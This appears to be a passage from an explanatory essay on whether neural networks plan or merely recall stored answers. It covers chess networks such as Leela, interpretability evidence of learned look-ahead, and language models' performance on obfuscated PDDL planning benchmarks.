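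Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to stop the network from dithering in won positions. When the network's five best moves all had values above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's top move among them. The Lichess ratings therefore include some search, but only in positions that were already overwhelmingly won.

### What search adds

The tournament included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search. A policy network can choose a move in a single forward pass by taking the move with the highest probability, while a value network has to evaluate the position after each legal move.

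| Program | How it chose a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network alone | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value network alone | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value network alone | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | Value of each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
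| Stockfish 16 | Search, 0.05 seconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 1.5 seconds for the position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The networks are the same with and without the simulations, so the improvement must come from the search. Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's rating and 566 to Leela's, compared with their policy networks alone. A 566-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 96%. Compared with the value networks alone, search still adds more than 400 points to each program. For Leela, it reduces the share of failed puzzles from 4.1% to 0.4%.

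Comparisons between programs are harder to interpret, because their training differs and some take the whole game as input instead of just the current position. Still, Leela's value network alone comes within about 50 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can evidently make up for a lot of missing search.

Other networks have since played better without search than Ruoss and colleagues' network. Monroe and Chalmers trained a transformer whose design takes account of how chess pieces move. Its policy reached 2347 on the same scale, with about one thirtieth of the earlier network's computation per move. Comparing the values of all legal moves raised this to 2385, a modest gain for the extra computation. The program remains well short of Leela with search.

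The two Stockfish rows show how much a program's playing strength depends on where it searches. Both versions spent about 1.5 seconds on a typical position. One had to divide that time equally among all legal moves, including hopeless ones. The other could concentrate on the moves that mattered, and finished 224 points higher.

Search also needs a decent network. Ye and colleagues trained small networks on the positions from 100,000 games and added a tree search with 100 simulations. The policy was rated 1467 alone and 1469 with search. With only 10,000 games, search added 111 points to a very weak player. If the network evaluates the positions search reaches badly, averaging more of its evaluations doesn't help much.

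In some positions, a learned judgement is better than an enormous search. Monroe and Chalmers describe a tournament game in which Leela, with a losing position, set up a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break through. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still gave itself a score that normally means a near-certain win. Its evaluation stayed far too high for more than 100 moves, because none of the lines it examined were long enough to show that it couldn't make progress. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave 92.8% probability to the only move that holds the draw, and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. They chose this example to show what their network does well, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

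### Is the network a table?

The puzzle results are evidence against the simplest version of the claim that Ruoss and colleagues' network just retrieves the 15.3 billion stored answers it learned from. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. Even if the network solved all of those from memory, it must have solved more than 95% of the rest without having seen those positions.

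Ordinary games overlap more with the training data. In a test set from a different month, 14.7% of the positions had also occurred in training, mostly in the opening. But Ruoss and colleagues had removed duplicates before training, so even the most common opening positions came up only a few times. When they kept the duplicates, so that common positions were as frequent as in real games, a smaller network solved 49.9% of puzzles instead of 83.3%.

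The network could still work like Chollet's hash table, which responds to a new situation with the answer for the most similar old one. This method suits chess badly, because moving one pawn can turn the best move into a blunder. In a position that Monroe and Chalmers discuss, their network gives its highest probability, 37%, to a pawn advance that traps a white rook. When they remove one white pawn so that the trap no longer works, the probability of that advance falls below 5% and another move ranks first. A crude measure of similarity would hardly distinguish the two positions.

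A rough storage calculation shows that the network can't contain all its training values verbatim. At 32 bits each, its 270 million parameters hold about 8.6 billion bits. Each training value is one of 128 bins, which takes 7 bits to store, so the 15.3 billion values take up about 107 billion bits, roughly 12 times as much.

This doesn't exclude a compressed table. At the endgame tables' rate of 0.35 bits per position, the training values would take up about 5.4 billion bits and fit. But a table of positions from real games would need extra space to record which positions it contains. An endgame table doesn't need that space because it lists every possible position in a fixed order.

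Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network is better evidence. Its 9 million parameters take up about 288 million bits, or one bit for every 53 training values, yet it solved 88.9% of the puzzles and reached a tournament rating of 2025. A compression scheme that fitted so many values into so little space would no longer be a table in the relevant sense, because it would have to work most of them out from regularities in chess, much as Levesque's one page of instructions replaces a book of 10^200 pages.

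So the network computes its values, but the calculation doesn't show how. It might combine thousands of learned patterns, such as exposed kings and trapped rooks, without considering any future move. Researchers have to examine the network's internals to find out.

### Unfamiliar chess

Another way to test what a network has learned is to change the game. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, the same for both sides, so memorised openings don't help. The pieces move as usual, apart from some details of castling. Ruoss and colleagues' smallest network had a rating of 1539 in Chess960 games against other programs on Lichess, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. They concluded that the change was too great for their models, though they didn't report testing the largest one.

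Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, examined separately whether a network still follows the rules and whether it still plays well, which a rating combines. They trained their own 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's preferred move. Before training, they removed every position with an abnormal set of pieces, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise when pawns reach the far side of the board.

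Ruoss and colleagues' program considers only legal moves, but Mészáros and colleagues let theirs choose any of the nearly 2,000 moves that can occur in chess. About 30 of these are legal in a typical position, so a random choice would almost always be illegal.

| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with abnormal sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
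| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with too many of one piece | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks against a bare king | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network almost always made legal moves, even on boards crowded with knights. In the unfamiliar puzzles, its only illegal moves involved pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield the king from attack, and it made this mistake in only 4 of 342 cases. A store of familiar positions wouldn't produce legal moves in unfamiliar ones, so the network must have learned how each piece moves in a form it can apply to new arrangements.

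The quality of the network's moves declined more. The Chess960 figure overstates the decline, because there are many good ways to start a game and the network may choose a different one from Stockfish. Full games are a better test. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, and it finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960.

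They also tested the network on Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. The network finished last, although 96% of its moves were legal. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Its habit of capturing pieces suited Black's new goal, but it had learned nothing about handling so many pawns.

These results come from a weak player, rated about 1550 in very fast games on Lichess, and a stronger network might adapt better. But they fit a general pattern. A network can learn the rules for a knight once, because they are the same on every board, but the value of a plan depends on the whole position, and the network has to estimate it from experience with other kinds of positions.

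A search program has an advantage in Chess960 because it works out the consequences of its moves from any starting position. But, like the planner with an outdated model, it goes wrong if its model of the game is wrong. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde, because it is designed to checkmate a king and one side in Horde has no king. Mészáros and colleagues therefore had to use a special version as the opponent.

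The network played both people and programs on Lichess, where its Chess960 rating was 1571, about the same as its rating in ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely heavily on familiar patterns and memorised openings. If so, Chess960 would handicap the network's human opponents about as much as the network, but would not handicap a search program.

### What strong players remember

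Psychologists have found signs that strong chess players depend on stored knowledge more than beginners do, which we might not expect if such knowledge were opposed to intelligence. Kuperwajs and colleagues recount that in the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while choosing a move, and found no difference between the stronger and the weaker ones. But when he asked them to memorise positions and set them up again, the stronger players put more of the pieces in the right places.

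In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether strong players just have better memories in general by adding scrambled positions, many of them impossible in a real game. Players reconstructed the real positions better. Chase and Simon proposed that players remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, much as a reader remembers words instead of separate letters.

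Psychologists still dispute how much of a master's strength comes from recognising patterns and how much from calculating. Some studies found no difference in search between experts and novices, while others found that experts search more. In other experiments, players chose moves under time pressure or while counting backwards, which should hinder calculation more than recognition. The experts' play suffered more than the novices'. One compromise is that players improve by calculating better until they are experts, and by recognising more patterns after that.

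Evidence from a simpler game suggests that pattern recognition and search can improve together. Researchers fitted a model that combines the two to human play in a version of four-in-a-row on a 36-square board. Experts planned further ahead than novices and overlooked fewer patterns. In a study of more than 12 million online chess games, players spent more time on positions where calculation was more useful, and this tendency was greater among stronger players. They seem to allocate their effort somewhat like the version of Stockfish that chose where to spend its 1.5 seconds.

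Good chess players, human or not, use stored knowledge to decide which moves to examine and to judge the positions where they stop calculating, so it is a mistake to treat such knowledge as the opposite of intelligence. Search added 566 points to Leela's strong policy network but only 111 and 2 points to Ye and colleagues' two weak ones, so calculation seems to help more when a player already has a lot of stored knowledge. Critics of lookup have a stronger case against a system that has only stored answers, such as the seven-piece endgame table, which plays perfectly with up to seven pieces on the board but has no answers for positions with eight.

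## Whether a chess network looks ahead before it moves

A chess network that gives up a knight to force checkmate may have worked out the mate. Or it may have learned from many games that this sort of sacrifice tends to win in similar positions. Both methods produce the same move, and both compute it rather than look it up.

Researchers have examined this question most closely in Leela's policy network. They run it without Leela's tree search, so any look-ahead must happen inside the network.

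The network's layout makes it easier to study than most. It is a transformer with 15 layers, and it keeps a separate list of 768 numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates the activations. After the last layer, the network computes the probability of a move from the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. If the network also represents future moves, the activations for the squares involved in those moves are the natural place to look.

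### Patching and probing

*Activation patching* tests whether a network uses a particular piece of information. The experimenter runs the network on a position and on a copy with one small change, such as a missing pawn. The experimenter then runs the original position again, but replaces the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the probability of the right move falls a lot, the original activations carried information that the network needed. If it hardly changes, either they carried no information that the network needed, or the network had the same information somewhere else.

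Researchers measure the fall in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right move. At 50% the odds are 1 and the log odds are 0. A fall of 1.88 from there reduces the odds to e^(−1.88), or about 0.15, which is a probability of 13%. The same fall would reduce a probability of 90% to 58%.

*Probing* tests whether a network's activations contain particular information. The experimenter trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict some fact, such as where a piece will land two moves later, from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the fact in a form that is easy to extract. But the network may not use the fact, and the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. To check how much the probe can compute by itself, experimenters train the same probe on a network with random parameters.

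### A knight sacrifice on g6

The main example in Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, is a puzzle in which White gives check by moving a knight to g6. Black's king is in the corner, on h8, and White's queen covers its escape square. Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn in front of the king. This opens the h-file, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's moves separately, so the rook's move is the third.

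The researchers wanted puzzles in which familiar patterns would not be enough. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of the network could solve. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong, since it might have been following another line that they couldn't identify. In the roughly 22,500 puzzles they kept, or 2.5% of the original set, the opponent has one clear reply, so there is a single third move to look for.

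The researchers also used the weaker network to choose the altered positions for patching. They generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected the full network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network's output. These changes matter for reasons the weaker network does not detect.

In the example, the altered square is h6, which lies between the rook's future square and the king. When Jenner and colleagues patched one square at a time, h6 mattered most in the early layers and g6 in the late ones. They expected both results, because the two inputs differ only at h6 and the network computes the probability of the knight's move partly from g6. In the middle layers, however, the most important square was h4, where the rook moves only on White's next turn.

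The same thing happened on average across the whole set. Patching the landing square of the third move in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, except the altered square and the landing square of the first move. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 37%. This average overstates the effect of a typical other square, because it uses the largest of about 61 effects in each puzzle.

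If information about h4 influences the decision to play on g6, something has to carry that information to g6. In this transformer, components called *attention heads* copy information between squares. Each of the network's 360 heads has 4,096 weights, one for every ordered pair of squares. Jenner and colleagues found that patching one head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than patching any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, that head's largest weight was for copying information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first.

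They then set only that weight to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The single weight's effect is large for one number out of about 1.5 million, but it was smaller in most puzzles, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

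Other heads seem to compute what a piece will do after it moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares the rook would then attack. When the researchers blocked this flow in puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

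Finally, they trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. The accuracy was this high partly because of how the puzzles were selected, since an ordinary position may have no single best move two turns ahead.

### How far and how often

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments from the third move, which is only the player's second, to the fifth and seventh, the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz thinks this is close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. Patching the landing square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most of the puzzle groups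 he examined.

Cruz also found that the mechanism varies with the type of puzzle. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the sacrifice on g6. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect. Such sacrifices are common in the selected set, where the first two moves land on the same square in 83% of puzzles, compared with 47% before selection. The average results therefore describe this kind of tactic better than chess in general.

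Look-ahead doesn't always show up, even in the selected puzzles. Jenner, who led the research, told Filan (2024) in a podcast interview that the interventions had no effect in some of them. He had explanations for the ones he checked by hand, but didn't think readers had to accept them. In a comment on his LessWrong post about the research, he added that the mechanisms are much rarer in random positions. He guesses that the network always does some look-ahead, but that simpler rules often decide the move without it.

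### Patterns that span several moves

A LessWrong user called p.b. offered a different explanation of the results, first in those comments and then in a post, *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). A network could learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it would learn the exceptions, such as positions where a black knight on g2 guards h4 or a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

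Such a network would also need information about h4, and patching that square would also spoil its choice. We already know that the network has the relevant information somewhere, because it chooses correctly. p.b. argues that what matters is how that information "got there".

This is a good objection to the patching result for h4, but a weaker one to the results for the attention heads. A network that stored a list of separate patterns could be correct without passing information through the same few heads in thousands of different positions. Cruz also found that the head in layer 12 matters for some fifth and seventh moves. Jenner replied to p.b. that the heads, and more arguably the probe, point to a mechanism that many positions share.

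p.b. accepts that a network may have general components, such as one that works out which squares a bishop can reach. But if no training game contained a bishop blocking this particular mate, p.b. expects a pattern matcher to miss it, even though it has a component for bishop moves. A player who looks ahead would go through the moves and find the block. The disagreement is therefore about whether the network can combine its components in ways that training never required.

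Jenner doesn't see a clear line between pattern matching and look-ahead. A network that has learned about a bishop blocking a rook's mate on h4 might apply this only on h4, or anywhere on the h-file, or to every mate by a rook, or even to a rook that traps a queen. Each step is only a little more general than the last. p.b. replied that the argument works without a sharp boundary, as long as some part of this scale is clearly pattern matching and would still produce the paper's results.

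To separate the two explanations, p.b. proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate. The experimenter would remove one type of mate from the mate-prediction task but keep it in the move-prediction task, so the network would still learn to play the moves. If the network looks ahead, it could follow those moves to the end and recognise the mate, while a pattern matcher would have no example connecting the position with a mate. Jenner pointed out that if the two outputs share most of the network, the mate prediction might succeed for a narrow motif even when both outputs are simple.

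### A test on composed problems

p.b. also ran a related test on the existing network, using the value it gives each position. A player who finds a forced mate knows that the game is won. If the network chooses the right first move because it has found the mate, its value should therefore be high. If it has only recognised a promising type of move, its value may be much lower.

The test used composed chess puzzles, which are often unlike positions from real games. From nearly 194,000 of these, p.b. kept 1,895 in which White has exactly one winning move. The network chose that move slightly more than half the time. But it gave White an average winning probability of only about 40% in the puzzles it solved, compared with about 30% in those it failed. It also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although longer calculations should be harder. When White was far enough behind in material,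 the network gave White almost no chance of winning, even if it had chosen the winning move.

These results are good evidence that the network often finds the first move of a composed problem without having worked out the win. Jenner agreed, and suspected that many of the correct moves were partly luck because the problems were so hard. His own set excluded such cases as far as possible by including only problems where the full network gave the right move a probability above 50% and the weaker network gave it less than 5%. He predicted that patching would have smaller effects on p.b.'s problems.

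p.b. and Jenner disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. p.b. concluded that the results were consistent with a network that relies mostly on patterns, with look-ahead occasionally helping. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of the network's strength comes from look-ahead.

They still disagree about what a network that learned to search would look like. A search algorithm needs much less stored knowledge than a pattern matcher, which improves by storing more. p.b. therefore expects a network that learns to search to reach a turning point in training, after which it discards much of what it has stored. Researchers have seen something like this in small artificial tasks, where a network first memorises the examples and later switches to a general rule. p.b. sees no sign of such a turning point in Leela.

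Jenner describes a scale that runs from a literal lookup table to brute-force tree search with no learned judgement. He thinks Leela is far from both ends. Stored knowledge starts to decrease as soon as a system moves away from the lookup table, so he sees no point on the scale where a network should suddenly drop its stored knowledge. He also expects most of Leela's parameters to hold knowledge and patterns.

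The absence of a turning point is weak evidence against look-ahead. Chess programs that search also store a great deal of knowledge. A network with 15 layers needs stored knowledge even more, because it can follow only short lines and has to choose them well. If such a network learned to look ahead, we would expect its look-ahead to depend on stored judgements throughout.

### Solutions that the network drops

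Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied some that it failed. After each layer, they read off the move that the network would have chosen if the remaining layers were skipped. The later layers mostly improve the network's play, and the last three add more than 1,100 Elo points. But in some puzzles, a middle layer ranks the right move first and the final output doesn't.

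The researchers call these *forgotten* puzzles. They had 8,648 after applying the same kind of selection as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to give each later move of the solution a probability above 50% after the earlier moves, so it could clearly continue the line after the right start. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. In about two thirds of all the puzzles, the network instead chose a quiet move, one that is neither a check nor a capture. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

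Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these positions to check whether look-ahead had failed in them. The landing square of the third move again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single weight in layer 12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects than before, partly because the right move started with a lower probability, but the mechanism was still working.

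Something else was therefore overriding it. Sandmann and colleagues used an old version of Stockfish to score how each possible move changes the safety of both kings and the threats on each side. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. The late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. This caution is sensible in most games because giving up a piece usually loses.

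To test whether this preference caused the failures, they used *steering*, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. They calculated the direction from ordinary positions, not puzzles. When they reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at the second-to-last layer, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions helped much less.

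Steering may not have restored a finished solution every time. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so a network that plays more boldly will do better on them whether or not it had already found the answer. The steering result is good evidence that a preference for safe moves causes many of the failures. The evidence that look-ahead contributed to the lost solutions comes mainly from the patching and from removing the weight in layer 12.

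The network's training objective can't easily explain the failures either. The policy learns to match the moves that Leela's tree search explores most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move. Training would have taught the network the solution if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The network seems to have applied a pattern that was right in the positions it trained on.

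A chess network can therefore find the right move by looking ahead and still play a wrong one, so whether it looks ahead and whether it acts on what it finds need separate evidence. Daw and colleagues proposed something similar for rats, in which a planning system and a system of stored values compete to control a single action. If other networks also find solutions they don't output, a test that records only final answers will sometimes underestimate what they have worked out, though those solutions are of no use to someone who has to rely on the answers.

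### From look-ahead to search

Researchers have also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get one stuck. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported it in *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (2025), and Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues described a mechanism in 2026. Sandmann and colleagues cite both as evidence that such mechanisms affect what a network does. Leela's network learned from the results of a tree search, so it had a planner to imitate. The Sokoban networks' model-free training provided only rewards, without a planner or a model of the game, but they apparently learned to plan anyway.

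Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that none of their main experiments shows that Leela's network searches. They followed one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several. Jenner explains in a post that a network could look ahead without searching. It could examine one promising line, find that the line fails, and then fall back on a move that generally looks safe.

Two results suggest that the network compares lines. Cruz examined 609 puzzles with an alternative line and reports that altering the squares involved in one line often led the network to choose the other. Jenner told Filan about an informal test on a few positions in which either of two first moves starts a mating sequence. Interfering with one of the moves left the network's estimate of its winning chances high, but interfering with both made the estimate fall by more than the two separate effects combined.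 We would expect this from a system that takes the better of two lines, as the agent in the Left/Right game does when it makes both choices, but also from one that has learned two patterns, if either is enough to signal a win.

Moves that the network rejects would make a better test. Suppose a capture with the queen looks attractive but allows a quiet reply that traps the queen. A network that searches has to work out that reply even though it will never make the capture. A probe should then be able to find the reply in the activations, and removing it should make the network choose the capture. Inserting a false reply should also make the network reject a capture that is actually sound. Jenner told Filan that his team could disrupt the network's best move but had not shown that adding information from a probe could make it choose a particular other move.

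The opponent's moves also need more study, because a search in chess depends on them. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that patching the landing squares of those moves had much direct effect, although Cruz's probes did detect some information about the moves. This may be because the opponent's reply is usually obvious in the chosen puzzles. Positions in which the opponent has two good replies, each requiring a different answer, would be more revealing, because a network that searches should have computed an answer to both. Jenner and colleagues left these positions out because they wouldn't have known which third move to look for.

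## Whether language models can plan on unfamiliar problems

Leela's network has learned only chess, so researchers can test its planning only on chess positions. But they can give a language model the rules of almost any problem. They can make up a small world, ask the model for a plan, and run the plan to see whether it works. If the problem is unfamiliar enough, a model that only retrieves stored answers should fail.

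### A task with three blocks

Researchers in automated planning usually write planning problems in a formal language called Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file defines the domain, which consists of the kinds of facts that can hold and the actions available. Another describes a particular task, with its objects, initial state and goal.

The best-known domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can lift a block only if it is empty and nothing is on top of the block. It can set the block down on the table, or on another block with nothing on top. Suppose that C is on A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This plan achieves it:

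1. Lift C off A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Lift B.
4. Put B on C.
5. Lift A.
6. Put A on B.

A program called a validator can check the plan one action at a time. It checks whether each action is allowed in the state that the earlier actions produced, and whether the final state meets the goal.

Even this small task requires some thought about later steps. An agent that starts with the first half of the goal will move C aside and put A on B, then have to take A off again to move B. An agent that starts with the second half can put B on C straight away, but A is then at the bottom of the pile.

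A researcher obfuscates the task by replacing every name with a random string, using the same string wherever the name occurs. "Lift" might become "qxv" and block A might become "m7t", but the rules stay the same. An ordinary planning program searches through the possible states and treats names as arbitrary labels, so obfuscation doesn't affect it. A model that retrieves its plans from text about stacking blocks should do much worse on the obfuscated task.

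In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published PlanBench, a collection of planning tasks for language models. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps. There is also an obfuscated version, called Mystery Blocksworld. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) recount in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that the models of that time were unreliable even on simple planning tasks and failed almost completely on obfuscated ones. Kambhampati, who describes what language models do as approximate retrieval, argued that they can't plan by themselves but can help a planning program.

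### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs, and generated 45 new tasks in each. Besides Blocksworld and Sokoban, the domains include running an elevator, delivering packages and making sandwiches for children with allergies. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks, and some plans have more than 1,000 steps. The 2026 version of the paper includes newer models.

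Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and couldn't use tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. A validator checked every plan. For comparison, Corrêa and colleagues gave the planning programs LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu up to 30 minutes per task. LAMA is a common baseline, and the other two each won a section of the 2023 competition.

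| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The best language model solved more tasks than the best planning program when the names were meaningful, and almost as many when they were random. Switching from meaningful to random names reduced the number of tasks solved to zero for GPT-4.1, by about a quarter for GPT-5, and by less than 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

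Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved 21 more sandwich tasks and 15 more in Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at a gate. But it solved 15 fewer in Rovers, where several vehicles explore a planet together, and 9 fewer in the elevator domain.

Corrêa and colleagues point out that language models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. In such domains, a model that works out a routine once can apply it to a task of any size. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moves every block to the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. This method always works and doesn't require comparing alternatives.

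Sokoban has no routine like this, because one bad push can get a box stuck for good. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini is weaker where planning most needs search, but it can solve some of these tasks, including 14 with random names.

Its Blocksworld routine can also use many unnecessary actions. If B is already on C, and A is on the table, two actions achieve the three-block goal. Taking everything apart first and rebuilding it requires six. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a success, however long. They did not test *optimal* planning, which requires a shortest plan, and say that planning programs still have a decisive advantage there. A language model also can't guarantee that its plan is valid, so someone has to check it.

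The models also use far more computation than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory and typically solved a task within seconds. DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips. A planning program is usually the better tool for anyone who already has a problem written in PDDL.

### What random names rule out

A model could still recognise an obfuscated problem from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in the text that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote before answering. It regularly identified four of the eight domains: Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (the package deliveries) and Floortile (robots painting a floor). For example, it inferred that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. It never identified the sandwich, elevator, Rovers or Spanner domains.

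In the four domains it did not identify, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 134 tasks, down from 141 with ordinary names, a loss of 5.0% (4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks per domain). In the domains it recognised, it solved 97, down from 104, a loss of 6.7%. Corrêa and colleagues infer that the model's ability is more than recall of known domains. The comparison supports this inference, because a model that depended on recognising the domain should have lost far more tasks in the domains it did not identify.

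These differences are too small to be strong evidence. In Transport, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks with random names than with ordinary ones, so chance alone can apparently change the count for a domain by several tasks. A model can also use what it knows about a type of problem without naming the type. Delivering sandwiches to certain tables is similar to delivering packages to certain cities, and random names don't hide that similarity.

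The losses of two other models look more like the effect of recall. In the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised, GPT-5 fell from 73 solved tasks to 43 and DeepSeek R1 from 50 to 12. In the other four, GPT-5 fell from 132 to 109 and DeepSeek R1 from 107 to 81. People have written a great deal about Blocksworld and Sokoban, and these models may have relied on remembered methods that they couldn't retrieve without the familiar words. But both models also solved fewer tasks in the four recognised domains to begin with, so those domains may be harder for them, and any extra difficulty may reduce success more on harder tasks.

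Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote considerably more before answering when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. We would expect this from a general method that works more slowly without helpful words. The results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the strongest models find their plans through familiar wording. They are weaker evidence against more abstract retrieval, because the new tasks came from existing domains. A stricter test would use domains that don't closely resemble any published ones.

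### Why a later study found a larger drop

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported a much larger effect in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026). They gave a model the same 40 Blocksworld tasks five times, each time replacing more of the names for facts and actions. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of the tasks when no names were replaced, 47.5% when half were, and 40.0% when all were. It never declined to answer, but it more often proposed actions that were malformed or not allowed as more names were replaced.

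These tasks were tiny, with at most eight blocks and ten steps. The results differ from Corrêa and colleagues' mainly because of the model, Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 that was not trained to write long chains of thought. Debnath and colleagues also limited its output to 2,048 tokens. They say they lacked the resources to test frontier models and make no claim about them. Their result is consistent with GPT-4.1's, which isn't a reasoning model either.

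The size of the drop is also uncertain. The model went from solving 27 of 40 tasks to solving 16, and the 95% confidence intervals, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly. In a separate test with other Blocksworld tasks, the same model solved 30.0% with ordinary names and 35.0% with uninformative ones. That test used different tasks for each kind of name, so it doesn't cancel the main result, but it shows how much the score depends on which 40 tasks the model gets.

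Reasoning training alone doesn't remove the effect of names. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, lost 41% of its tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' test. Something else must have improved between it and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the companies haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to tell what.

### Long corridors

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested long plans with a simplified version of Sokoban. The player stands at one end of a straight corridor, with the goal at the other end and one box in between, so the only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The corridors were between 5 and 100 squares long, and the models were DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B. Accuracy fell once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and in the longest corridors the models failed almost completely.

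The task mostly requires counting. A model has to count a row of identical characters and then write the same move that many times. As in the Tower of Hanoi, rare errors at each step add up, so models would fail much more often on long corridors than on short ones. In their abstract, Monti and colleagues suggest that the failures show a basic limit on how far models can plan ahead, but later in the paper they also give counting as the main reason.

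Another of their experiments supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini described each corridor in PDDL and passed the description to a planning program, which can't lose track of its position in a corridor. Accuracy improved only modestly. The descriptions rarely contained syntax errors, but many of them led to plans with too few moves. The model must have made those mistakes when it read the map, because the program did all the planning.

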